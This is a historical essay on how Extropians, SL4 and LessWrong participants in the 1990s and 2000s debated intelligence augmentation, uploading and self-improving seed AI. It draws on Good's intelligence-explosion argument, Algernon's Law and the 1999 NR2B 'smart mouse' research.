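# Uploading, Brain Enhancement and the Intelligence Explosion in the Online Debates of the 2000s

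## The mailing lists, the people and the ideas they started from

Between the late 1990s and about 2010, futurists on two mailing lists, Extropians and SL4, and later on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, argued over how intelligence greater than any human's would first arise. They considered three main routes. Intelligence augmentation (IA) means making living people smarter with drugs, genetic changes, surgery, implants or computer tools. A pill that doubled the number of digits a person could hold in mind would count. An upload is a person whose mind runs on a computer as a detailed model of that person's brain. For example, a running model made from a scan of a chess player's brain would be an upload if it remembered the player's old games and played in the same style. A seed AI is a program designed to understand and improve its own code. It might rewrite the routine that searches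 its memory, then use the time saved to look for the next improvement.

The participants also disagreed about what would happen afterwards. Some expected an intelligence explosion, a feedback process in which smarter minds make still smarter minds, so that intelligence rises very fast. Others thought the feedback would be weak or slow.

Little of this took place in universities. The philosopher David Chalmers, who brought the subject to an academic journal at the end of the period, observed that it had been discussed mostly in internet forums, popular books and workshops. He suspected that its speculative flavour had put academics off (Chalmers 2010, *The Singularity*). The primary record is therefore largely e-mail and blog posts.

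### The four forums

Extropians was the oldest of the four lists. It belonged to the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation that promoted technology as a way past human limits, including death and ordinary intelligence. The institute's president was the British-born philosopher Max More. In *Extropy Institute information*, More (1997) dated the list to 1991 and called it the institute's most popular service. A reporter for The Observer (1995), who met a group of Extropians in a Los Angeles-area apartment, described a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians.

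The list was busy. The announcement of *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable archive, reports about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or around 45 messages a day. Technical trouble ended the old list, and subscribers rebuilt it on a new platform. The archive holds 256,000 messages over twenty years, including those from the successor list.

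Traffic on that scale wore people out. In *META: Extropians list to become two lists*, More (1998) announced a members-only list, alongside the open one, for people who no longer wanted to debate the basics. A year later Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and one of the list's most prolific writers, launched a restricted list for people who wanted to bring about superhuman intelligence as fast as possible. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) recorded three standing complaints about the Extropians list: too little talk of what to do now, too few people with the means to do anything, and too many poor posts.

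SL4 grew out of the same impatience. Yudkowsky had ranked ideas about the future by "shock level", or how far they went beyond what a listener already accepted, and SL4 was the mailing list for level four, the most shocking. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. According to a participant's memoir, *my recollection of how this all got started*, people discussed wild ideas of every kind on SL4, but artificial general intelligence was the largest topic, and they repeatedly argued about its safety. The memoir also says that activity began to fall off after a couple of years and that the list was nearly silent by 2011.

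By then the argument had moved to blogs. The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning, in November 2006. An early snapshot lists 21 contributors, several of them veterans of the Extropians list. Hanson and Yudkowsky held their long debate on the intelligence explosion there in late 2008. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts from the blog as the initial content for LessWrong, a community site where readers could publish and vote, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-time list member, wrote in *everything-list and the Singularity*, a message to another mailing list, that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored LessWrong and that Yudkowsky effectively owned it. LessWrong drew some 15,000 page views a day at its early peak.

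### The recurring figures

Six of the people whose arguments recur were on that early list of Overcoming Bias contributors. Hanson, of George Mason University, had worked in AI research before turning to economics. Yudkowsky had no university training, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, founded the Future of Humanity Institute. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, joined him there, and in 2008 the two wrote a study of what copying a brain would require. Hal Finney was a programmer who, according to CryptoCoinsNews, helped with the early development of the encryption program PGP. Carl Shulman, the youngest of the group, wrote on the strategy and economics of advanced AI.

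The other four are less well known outside the lists. Eugen Leitl was a chemist by training who posted from Germany. Robert Bradbury worked on the biology of ageing and wrote about "Matrioshka brains", hypothetical computers built in shells around a star. Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur who co-founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky and helped fund it. The fourth signed his messages only as "den Otter".

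### Good's argument

Most of these people took their starting point from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. The argument in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, fits into a few sentences, and its steps are these:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
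2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

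Step 4 needs slightly more argument than Good gave, and Chalmers supplies it. A machine that is better than any human at designing machines can produce one more intelligent than the best machine humans could design. If humans designed the first machine, it can therefore produce one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

Critics can challenge the argument at several points. It assumes that intelligence is a quantity that can be compared between systems. It also assumes that machines able to build better machines will do so, though Chalmers allows for "defeaters" such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or a deliberate ban. It leaves open how large each improvement is and how long it takes, and most of the later debate was about these two questions. Machines could keep getting better even if the improvements shrank or each took a generation.

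A second argument, often made alongside Good's, gave a reason to expect the fast progress that Good's did not establish. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four years, by which time speed would have passed every finite level if physics allowed it. Chalmers traces this "speed explosion" to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. It is logically separate from Good's argument, because processors might grow faster without limit while the minds on them became no cleverer, and cleverer minds might follow one another at a steady pace.

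Good thought that designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to build an ultraintelligent machine. He expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century.

### Vinge's four routes

Good wrote about machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, widened the question to any being of greater than human intelligence. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, lists four ways in which science might produce one:

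- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as a superhuman entity;
- links between computer and user so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the natural human intellect.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the routes that start from people "intelligence amplification" (IA) and thought them probably much easier than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also suggested that chess tournaments admit teams of human and computer, and thought the internet might bring about the event before anything else did. He had hoped to find IA safer as well,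 but admitted that he had not, because enhanced individuals could form a sinister elite, and a mind built from scratch might be gentler than one with millions of years of predatory ancestry.

Uploading is not among the four. The Extropians took the idea from *Mind Children*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, a book Vinge cited for his hardware estimates. Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, reserve the word "uploading" for a gradual procedure in which tiny computers replace a living brain's neurons one by one, each doing the work of the cell it replaces, so that consciousness is never interrupted and no duplicate is created. They expected an uploaded mind to run hundreds or thousands of times faster than a biological one. Later writers used "uploading" for any method, including slicing and scanning a dead brain.

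Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind whose only advantage is that kind of speed. He doubted that this was the central issue, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would ever add up to one human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would need a better kind of mind. An upload is at first only weakly superhuman, and how much that would matter became one of the main disputes.

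Dates like Vinge's were based on hardware, as a calculation in the FAQ shows. It assumes that the brain has 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing up to 1,000 times a second, and so handles 10<sup>17</sup> bits a second. In 1998, computers that could be bought for the cost of an engineer handled about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup>, which is 50,000 times less. If computing power doubles every two years, sixteen doublings close the gap in 32 years, around 2030; the FAQ gives 2035 as the most common guess for the Singularity. Every input was open to doubt. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another suspected the factor was closer to ten billion. The calculation also leaves out software, which Chalmers, writing in 2010, considered the real bottleneck.

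### Three meanings of "Singularity"

Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence "the Singularity", a point beyond which existing models of the future no longer work. The word soon covered other ideas. The FAQ alone gives two meanings, Vinge's and the moment when technological progress is fastest, just before physical limits begin to slow it. Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mashing different theories together and distinguished three, each with a modest core and a much bolder strong form.

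| Sense | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did | Progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so one can date inventions in advance | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than any gadget could | To predict such a mind one would have to be as smart, so the future beyond it is wholly unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
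| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can improve intelligence further, which closes a loop | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, until physical limits stop the process | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

The strong claim in the last row depends on how many further improvements each improvement to a mind leads to on average, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average is 0.9 further improvements of similar size, one initial improvement yields nine more and the process dies out. If the average stays above one, the process grows until something outside it intervenes. Good's steps show that there is a loop, but not whether the average is above or below one.

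Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another but the strong ones conflict. Extending today's curve of computer speed to 2099 means predicting what happens after smarter minds arrive, which the strong event-horizon claim rules out. It also assumes that progress will keep its old pace once minds far faster than ours are in charge of it, which contradicts the strong explosion claim. The strong explosion claim is also incompatible with the strong event-horizon claim, because it is a fairly detailed prediction about a period that is supposed to be unpredictable.

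Yudkowsky was a party to the dispute, and his scheme groups his own view with those of respected thinkers, but it is still a good guide to the old threads. It explains how two posters could both reject "the Singularity" and agree on nothing else. Good's argument is unaffected by doubts about Kurzweil's curves or by the claim that economics would still apply to superhuman minds, a theme of the Extropians' two-week discussion of Vinge's concept in 1998. Usage never settled. Yudkowsky held that Vinge's sense was the original one, whereas Chalmers took Good's explosion as the core meaning. It is clearest to use "Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arrives and the future becomes hard to predict, and "intelligence explosion" for the feedback process that may or may not follow.

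### How far to trust an old post

The lists have an advantage over books and memoirs because they let a historian watch a position change under criticism. Each message is dated, often to the second, and people wrote to persuade one another that week, without thinking about how the argument would look twenty years later.

They also wrote quickly. Yudkowsky's 1999 announcement of his new list gives the launch date as 11 April in one place and "Sunday, March 11th" in another, but 11 March was a Thursday that year. The slip is harmless, but they wrote estimates of brain capacity and forecasts of the end of the human era just as hastily, so a figure in a single message deserves no more weight than its author gave it.

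The surviving record is incomplete. The archived copy of that same announcement is missing the name of the new list, and several of its sentences stop halfway. Most of the links in the old Extropians messages are dead, and about a year and a half of traffic is missing between the main archive and that of the successor list. At least some posts from before 1998 were meant to be public, although some later accounts treat everything from that period as private by agreement among subscribers. A copy of the list rules from October 1996, in the message *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, included a warning that posts would appear in a public archive. Other exchanges were private from the start, because members of the Singularitarian list had to treat any message not marked "public" as semi-confidential. Documents that people updated for years can mix material from different dates. The surviving copy of the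 FAQ, for example, contains both a calculation for 1998 and remarks about processor speeds that must have been written years later.

Finally, some authors have disowned what they wrote. Yudkowsky asks visitors to his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." This includes the speed-explosion passage of 1996 and its forecast of a Singularity by 2021; by 2010 he had marked the whole article obsolete. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, still counts the early predictions as part of his forecasting record and finds little sign that he learned from the ones that failed. That is a fair point about how far to trust his later forecasts, but it has less bearing on the early arguments themselves, which other people answered at the time and whose merit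 doesn't depend on who now believes them. Posts from 1999 are good evidence of what people argued then, but Yudkowsky's are poor evidence of what he thought five years later.

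## The case for making human brains smarter

Vinge had thought that raising human intelligence would probably be much easier than building a mind from nothing. Two members of the Extropians list, Robert Bradbury and Samantha Atkins, turned that view into a plan. (Samantha Atkins and Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute were different people.)

Atkins made her proposal in September 2000, in a thread titled *Why would AI want to be friendly?* Other members were debating whether to evolve the first artificial mind inside a computer or to scan an animal's brain. Atkins suggested starting with human volunteers, who would gradually add hardware and software to themselves, first outside the body, then more tightly connected to it, and finally inside it.

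Atkins's main reason was safety. If people themselves become the more intelligent beings, humans stay involved throughout, and the resulting intelligence is more likely to care about humanity. Recent advocates of enhancing people for the sake of AI safety share this hope. In a second message that day, Atkins added that the process was already under way. People carried computers in bags and pockets, and this equipment, though primitive, was moving closer to the body. She also saw "great economic and creative advantage" in augmentation of any size. Companies would therefore develop it even if they did not believe in a Singularity, whereas a partial upload would benefit nobody.

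Her boldest claim was that augmentation had to come before AI. She doubted that people were bright enough, or worked together well enough, to build a full AI. The job might take another decade or two of better hardware, and it also needed large advances in theory and much deeper thought about the consequences. On this view, anyone in a hurry to build AI should first augment the people who would build it.

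Bradbury had reached a similar position a year earlier by asking which technology anyone would have a reason to work on. Eugen Leitl had written that enhancing humans was so hard that one would essentially need to be able to upload them first, and that anything less was insignificant. Bradbury replied that uploading faced a catch-22, because nobody would build an interface between uploads and the outside world until uploads existed, and nobody would upload without one. Brains already exist, so a link between a brain and an external computer would have users from the start. He thought brain implants had shown that such links were feasible but lacked bandwidth. He claimed only that these links would come first, and conceded that "exponential" enhancement might require uploading.

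### Neurohacking and Bradbury's offer

People on the lists called the more invasive kind of augmentation "neurohacking", which meant altering the brain's hardware, rather than its habits or knowledge, to raise ability. Yudkowsky used the word mainly for surgery that would shift neurons from one ability to another, and elsewhere he included drugs. He distinguished changes to the brain's hardware from changes to the mind's contents because people had been trying out better ways of thinking for two and a half thousand years, and he believed there were limits to what changing the contents could achieve.

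In August 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he would love to work on neurohacking but expected the public and governments to prevent it. In *Neurohacking*, Bradbury (1999) thought that demand would overcome the resistance. He took roughly half of the variation in intelligence to be inherited, though he allowed that the figure was disputable. Once researchers had found the genes and a doctor could read them for a few dollars, parents who expected to spend about $500,000 raising a child would want to select for intelligence, and later to engineer it. Adults would then see themselves as handicapped and ask for the same improvements. Bradbury offered "better than even money" that Yudkowsky would have the chance to neurohack adults by about 2010 to 2015.

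Yudkowsky replied, "Too late." He argued that for a real gain in intelligence, enhancement would have to start in childhood, ideally in infancy, and the child would not be most productive until about age 15. Even a project that began the next day might not produce results before the Singularity. Adults would need only a few months to adjust, but he expected them to gain more in self-awareness and self-control than in raw ability. His objection was about timing, and it applied only if AI was expected within about fifteen years.

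### Algernon's Law

Yudkowsky also had a more general reason to expect trouble, which he stated in *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky 1996): "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He revised the web page in 1999 and later disowned it along with his other early work. The name comes from the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*.

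If a simple change to the brain could make people much smarter with no drawbacks, a mutation probably produced it at some point over many generations. If the change also helped its carriers survive and have children, natural selection would have spread it to everyone by now. Nobody has it, so either the change is not simple, the gain is not large, or there is a drawback.

The law applies only to changes that a mutation could have made, so it is no argument against writing, computers or penicillin. It also covers only simple changes, so it does not rule out combining many small improvements. Yudkowsky compared it to Murphy's Law, which engineers keep in mind without treating it as absolute.

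An argument about "smart drugs" on the Extropians list in May 1997 made him spell out what the costs might be. Anders Sandberg had called it very unlikely that such drugs would have only good effects, and another member cited Algernon's Law in support. A third, Michael Bowling, objected that the law protects genes and not people, and that as an Extropian he did not care about the fitness of his genes. In reply, Yudkowsky (1997), in *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, distinguished three kinds of cost:

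- A cleverer person might do worse socially, or lose interest in having children. Bowling could accept that cost, but Yudkowsky thought it seldom the only one.
- The brain might run into a physical limit, such as the energy it uses or the width of the mother's hips.
- One mental ability might improve only by taking resources from another.

He thought the last kind was the most important and illustrated it with arithmetic. In his example, an ability works by searching a tree of possibilities, with one neuron for each end point. A tree with 2 branches at each step and a depth of 10 steps needs about 1,000 neurons (2<sup>10</sup>). Another 1,000 neurons would let it search 11 steps deep, so doubling the neurons adds only 10 per cent to the depth. A person might also have two abilities with a million neurons each, one searching 10 steps deep with 4 branches at each step and the other 5 steps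 deep with 16 branches. If the first takes all the neurons of the second, its depth rises from 10 steps to 10.5, a gain of 5 per cent, and the person loses the second ability entirely.

This assumes that thinking resembles exhaustive search, where each extra step multiplies the work required. If an ability improved in proportion to the neurons behind it, the trade-off would look much better. Yudkowsky offered the search tree for the sake of discussion. It shows how a trade-off could be a bad one, but not that brains face that particular trade-off.

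He listed several ways around the law. Engineers can make changes that required too many resources to evolve, such as neurons that work twice as fast on eight times the energy. They can combine changes that are harmful alone but compensate for one another, which would take aeons to evolve together. They can remove traits that serve the genes and not the person, such as boredom and frustration, although these may also prompt useful thinking. Or a person can accept a trade-off and become brilliant at one thing but poor at others.

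### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Nick Bostrom and Sandberg later turned this reasoning into a test for any proposed enhancement in *The Wisdom of Nature*, a 2009 chapter. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe updated it in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021). The challenge is to explain why, if the change would be beneficial, people have not already evolved that way. Anyone proposing the change should suspect a hidden drawback unless they have a good answer, in which case they may go ahead with more confidence.

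They accept three kinds of answer: the trade-offs have changed, evolution could not make the change, or evolution's "values" differ from ours. They divide the second kind into three, so there are five rows below. An earlier version of the first appears in Yudkowsky's 1997 message, and earlier versions of the others appear on his web page.

| Answer | Why people lack the trait | Example | Forerunner in Yudkowsky |
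|---|---|---|---|
| Altered trade-off | It cost more in the ancestral environment than it does now | More brain growth before birth, when food was scarce and no surgeon could help with the delivery | Limits on energy and head size |
| Fundamental inability | No mutation could produce it | Silicon chips that assist neurons | Fast computers, and more storage than the genome has |
| Local optimum | Each small step towards it makes matters worse | Losing the appendix, since smaller ones become infected more often | Packages of changes that are harmful one by one |
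| Lag | It has had too few generations to spread | Digesting milk as an adult, which about 35 per cent of adults can do | The slow rise that he supposed in average IQ |
| Value discordance | People want it but it does not help their genes | Contraception | Freedom from boredom |

The first row gives the best case for biological enhancement. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and around 60 per cent in newborns. An ancestor whose brain used more energy risked starving. A well-fed person today would only need to eat a little more, which Bostrom and colleagues think many people would consider worthwhile. Beneficial mutations can also take a long time to spread. In their example, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes 9,200 generations to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. At 25 years a generation,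 that is 230,000 years, so a mutation that brings a modest improvement could still be rare.

Other proposals, such as using caffeine or modafinil to stay awake, meet the challenge less well. Sleep does more than save energy, and biologists understand its other functions poorly. The challenge therefore remains unanswered even if people no longer need to save that energy, and the three advise caution.

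The later version starts with the exceptions to Yudkowsky's rule and makes the burden of proof explicit. It also separates the two kinds of augmentation. The genes and drugs that Bradbury hoped for have to meet the challenge case by case. A link to a computer, which both Bradbury and Atkins wanted, meets it almost immediately because no animal could have evolved a silicon chip, provided that evolution could not have achieved the same effect by other means. But Leitl's objections were about whether the chip could be built, which the challenge does not address.

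### The mice of 1999

In his reply to Leitl on 2 September 1999, Bradbury cited as evidence news he had just seen of a gene that made mice more intelligent. The paper, *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice* (Tang, Shimizu and colleagues, 1999), appeared in *Nature* the same day. It came from a team led by Joe Tsien at Princeton and described a change to a single gene.

The gene carries the instructions for NR2B, one part of the NMDA receptor, a molecule at the junctions between neurons. The receptor works as a coincidence detector, opening only when a chemical signal arrives from one neuron while the receiving neuron is already active. It then lets in calcium, which starts the process that strengthens the connection. Receptors with NR2B stay open longer, so they register coincidences more strongly, but animals make less NR2B as they grow up. Tsien suspected that this was one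 reason children learn languages more easily than adults.

The team injected extra copies of the gene into mouse embryos, designed so that the additional NR2B would build up in the forebrain after birth and remain high in adults. David Leff (1999), reporting for *BioWorld Today*, described four tests against ordinary mice:

- The altered mice remembered objects that they had explored for five minutes four to five times longer.
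- They showed more fear on returning to a chamber where they had received mild shocks, whether after an hour, a day or ten days.
- When the shocks stopped, they learned sooner that the chamber was safe.
- They learned where a platform lay hidden under water in three sessions, where ordinary mice needed six.

The third result, that the mice also unlearned the fear faster, matters because stronger fear alone might have meant only that they were more anxious. Tang, Shimizu and colleagues concluded that genetic enhancement of "intelligence and memory" in mammals was feasible. Their evidence supports the claim about memory much better than the one about intelligence, since all four tests measured how fast an animal learned or how long it remembered.

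Later experiments support the memory finding. Lee (2014) reports in a review, *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice*, that the altered mice kept their advantage in old age and did better in a test of working memory. In *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009) made the same change in rats, and it improved their memory too.

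Within eighteen months, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001) reported a drawback in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*. The mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly to pain from inflammation. The extra NR2B was also present in two forebrain areas that process pain. When the researchers injected an irritant under the skin, the altered mice licked the spot more, as did a second line of mice with the same change. This is close to what Algernon's Law would predict, because the receptor that helps an animal remember a maze also helps its pain persist after an injury.

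Other strains have different drawbacks. Jonah Lehrer (2009), in a feature for *Nature*, counted at least 33 strains of mice with enhanced learning or memory. Alcino Silva, a neuroscientist who had created one of them, told Lehrer that some did very well in complex mazes and badly in simple ones, "as if they remember too much". Silva's own strain learned well but was frightened by fairly harmless things. Two strains in Lee's list of nearly fifty entries were better than normal in the water maze but worse at remembering where they had received a shock.

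*Molecular and Genetic Determinants of the NMDA Receptor for Superior Learning and Memory Functions* (2014) compared mice with different versions of the NMDA receptor. Stronger connections between neurons improved memory only if the brain could still weaken other connections. Mice in which that ability was impaired had worse long-term memory, perhaps because weakening connections removes background noise.

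One strain of mice shows why the law is hard to test. Mice without a gene called RGS14 learned and remembered better, and the scientists could find nothing wrong with them. "It may be that these mice are hallucinating, and you just can't tell," Serena Dudek, one of the scientists, told Scientific American. She assumed there must be a reason evolution had kept the gene. She may be right, but anyone who believes in hidden drawbacks can say the same about any result. The law is about survival and reproduction in the wild, which experiments in a laboratory with free food and no predators do not measure. It gives researchers a good reason to keep looking for side effects, but it is little help in predicting which ones will appear.

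### Leitl's objections and Atkins's reply

Leitl's objections to Atkins in September 2000 were based on engineering rather than evolution. He accepted that augmentation would work in principle, but argued that it was slow, that it was technically demanding, that it was ethically difficult and risky because it involved brain surgery, and that it tried to join two very different systems, neural and digital.

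Atkins agreed that enhancing human brains was slow but did not think this counted against it, since it was happening anyway, "bit by bit". She noted that many people expected white-collar workers to be online almost continuously by 2009, and she thought wearable computers would come next. Leitl thought that implants would have to be compatible with living tissue and would probably need nanotechnology, but Atkins thought an AI was at least as hard to build. She expected several steps to come before surgery, and thought that by the time people reached it, medical nanotechnology or something like it would make it safer.

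The last objection went largely unanswered. Leitl argued that a designer who wants to connect a chip to thought, and not just to a muscle or an eye, must know how the brain represents thoughts. Atkins replied that brain and chip would integrate more and more closely, which she called "an inevitable evolutionary step", but she did not suggest how anyone would solve the problem. A week earlier Leitl had described what a worthwhile implant would take: a couple of million connecting devices inside the skull, a powerful processor that could adapt to their signals, long training, a brain made more plastic than normal, and surgery as routine as filling a tooth. Yudkowsky agreed with nearly all of this but denied that the operation had to be cheap or common. He argued that "sometimes one mind is enough", so giving one person, or ideally two, a fast connection to a computer might be worth any price.

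A fifth objection, that AI would overtake augmented people, lay behind the other four. Leitl expected computers made of molecular circuits within 20 to 30 years. He thought programmers could then use artificial evolution to breed an AI, which would improve itself so fast that it would leave augmented people as far behind as everyone else. Augmentation, he thought, would have made "scarcely any headway" by then. This was also why he preferred to upload people before such an AI arrived.

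Atkins answered that augmenting people to some degree was known to be possible, but nobody knew whether human-level AI was possible in two or three decades. Leitl had also argued that the biological part would slow any cyborg down. In a message the next day, Atkins described a person directing several software agents that ran at full speed and evaluating their work. She wrote that slow judgement was better than none, and that no machine could provide judgement until human-level AI existed.

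Her reply works only up to a point. If the human's share of a job takes a tenth of the total time, even infinitely fast agents can make the whole job at most ten times faster. That is an enormous gain in a world without human-level AI, but in a world with it, the person becomes the bottleneck, as Leitl said. Atkins half admitted this. She argued that people should plan for a slow Singularity because doing so might give them more control for longer, but she did not claim that a slow one was certain.

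### How the forecasts turned out

The lists often conflated restoring a function lost to illness or injury with raising ability above the healthy range, but judging the forecasts requires separating the two. Bostrom and colleagues reserve the word "enhancement" for raising ability above the healthy range or adding wholly new capacities. Repair is easier because there is a known fault to correct, and Algernon's Law is no argument against it. Success at repair is therefore weak evidence that enhancement will follow.

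Implants have so far succeeded at repair. Since Bradbury wrote, surgeons have used electrodes to calm the tremor of Parkinson's disease and to let paralysed people move a cursor by trying to move a hand. These patients gain a great deal, but healthy people can already move a cursor faster without an implant. Atkins said she would be very surprised if implantable memory modules and auxiliary logic processors were not available within Leitl's 20 to 30 years. That period ends in 2030, and at the end of 2026 no clinic sells either to healthy people. The bandwidth that Bradbury wanted has grown, but joining two unlike systems is easier for movement than for memory or reasoning, because the patient and the engineer can both see where the cursor was meant to go.

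Whether Bradbury won his bet on adults depends on what counts as neurohacking. If drugs count, he had won by 2009. Lehrer reported that by then, people in universities and workplaces around the world were taking medicines for attention and sleep disorders without a prescription. But these drugs don't have the effect Bradbury had in mind. Bostrom and colleagues describe methylphenidate and amphetamine as aiding long, focused effort but reducing a looser and more observant kind of thinking, the sort of trade-off Yudkowsky predicted. Bradbury was writing about giving adults the genetic advantages of engineered children. By that standard he lost, because no gene treatment was known by 2015 to raise a healthy adult's intelligence. In 2021, Bostrom and colleagues were still introducing their genetic examples with "suppose" and "perhaps".

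The gene from the 1999 mice shows how far human brain enhancement has to go. Tsien had told Leff that the NMDA receptor is nearly identical in mice and people, and that altering human embryos faced no real technical barrier, only ethical and social difficulties. Doctors have since identified people who carry natural changes in the human version of the gene, GRIN2B. A global registry holds about 300 of them, according to the editorial *Patient perspectives on new therapies for genetic diseases* (2025). They have developmental delay or intellectual disability, from mild to profound, and many have epilepsy or autism. The change makes the receptor less active in some of them and more active in others, for whom the proposed treatment is a drug that blocks the receptor.

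These patients have an altered receptor from conception, while Tsien's mice had extra amounts of a normal part of the receptor, mostly in the forebrain and mostly after birth, so the two cases are not equivalent. But the comparison undermines the idea that a more active receptor simply means a better memory. It also shows that medicine has concentrated on bringing an abnormal receptor back to normal.

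Atkins was most accurate about augmentation that needs no surgery. Within a few years of the date she gave, office workers were carrying pocket devices with internet access. Her claim that people would have to become smarter before they could build a powerful AI has held up less well. The engineers who built the AI systems of 2026 had ordinary brains, though they also had search engines, fast computers and one another's code, which Atkins would have called augmentation in September 2000. Her claim holds if augmentation includes such tools, but it then gives no reason to work on the brain first.

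## The case for building a self-improving AI first

Atkins wanted to make people smarter so that they could build an AI, but Yudkowsky wanted to build the AI first. Between 1998 and 2001 he argued that a seed AI was the quickest route to greater-than-human intelligence, and that people should hurry to build one because something much worse might arrive before it. In *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998) announced his design to the Extropians list when it was about half written. One of its alternative titles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps", where "Power" meant a godlike intelligence. On 1 January 2000, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) published a second long document, on strategy, and gave 2010 as the target date.

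### Why a program might outrun a brain

The argument begins with the claim that a program can modify itself more easily and safely than a person can modify a brain. Source code is text, so a seed AI could open the file that holds its memory-search routine, change a line in a copy, time both versions and keep the faster one. If the change did damage, the AI could go back to the old file. A person who wants a better memory can't read the wiring responsible for it, has no spare brain to experiment on, and may not be able to undo a mistake.

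Yudkowsky also thought that an AI would have a natural gift for programming. In June 1999 a list member asked whether the AI would need a simulated world to live in, and Yudkowsky replied that it already had a richer one in code. People have a visual cortex that lets them take in a scene without effort, but Yudkowsky (2000) wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that they lack a "codic cortex" for software. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter. An AI with a built-in sense for code would see flaws in a program without effort.

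Speed is another argument for building AI first. An ordinary processor in 1999 ran at several hundred million cycles a second, so by the Extropian FAQ's figures it took several hundred thousand steps in the time a neuron took to fire once. The brain makes up for this by running all its neurons at the same time, so the chip has its full advantage only on work that must be done one step at a time.

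These differences led Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, to argue that a "human-level" AI would already be well past any person, because it would have every human ability plus fast, exact computation.

Yudkowsky was answering Max More, who was sure that human-level AI would come but did not see why it should immediately become drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. He strengthened it by adding that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might be a coincidence or might mark a bottleneck where every kind of mind gets stuck.

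Yudkowsky answered that the human level is no guide, because brains have never improved their own architecture. Genes lay it down, and learning tunes what runs on it without changing it. In February 2002 he called this "weak" self-improvement, in which an outside process that is already powerful adds to a store of content without becoming more powerful itself. Human culture grows this way. In "strong" self-improvement, the thing doing the improving also gets better. He concluded that the growth of culture and the evolution of early humans were both roughly exponential, but that a strongly self-improving mind might start more slowly and finish faster. About four years later he brought the same argument to a wider audience in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He wrote that people's discoveries help them make more discoveries, but the brain that makes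 them is much as it was ten thousand years ago, whereas an AI could rewrite the functions it uses for rewriting.

The 1998 message also contains a rough model of how the climb would go. Intelligence depends on power, meaning raw computing capacity, and on efficiency, meaning how much intelligence the program gets out of that capacity. A more intelligent AI writes more efficient code, which makes it more intelligent again. Yudkowsky considered two cases:

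- The first seed AI is crude and needs a hundred times the computing power of a brain. It stays stuck until it understands its own architecture. Once it becomes as efficient as a brain, its old level of intelligence takes up 1 per cent of the hardware and the other 99 per cent is free.
- The programmers do better than evolution, and the AI matches a human on a tenth of a brain's computing power. It then has no hardware in reserve and may be no better at design than its makers. It could stay at human level through two or three doublings of computer power, though he thought ten years was the limit.

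Yudkowsky expected a bottleneck followed by a "sharp snap upwards", which depended on there being spare hardware. In an exchange with Sandberg in January 1999, he argued that there would be, because software was harder to develop than hardware. By the time anyone had a working seed AI, he thought, computers would be well beyond what a human-level mind required.

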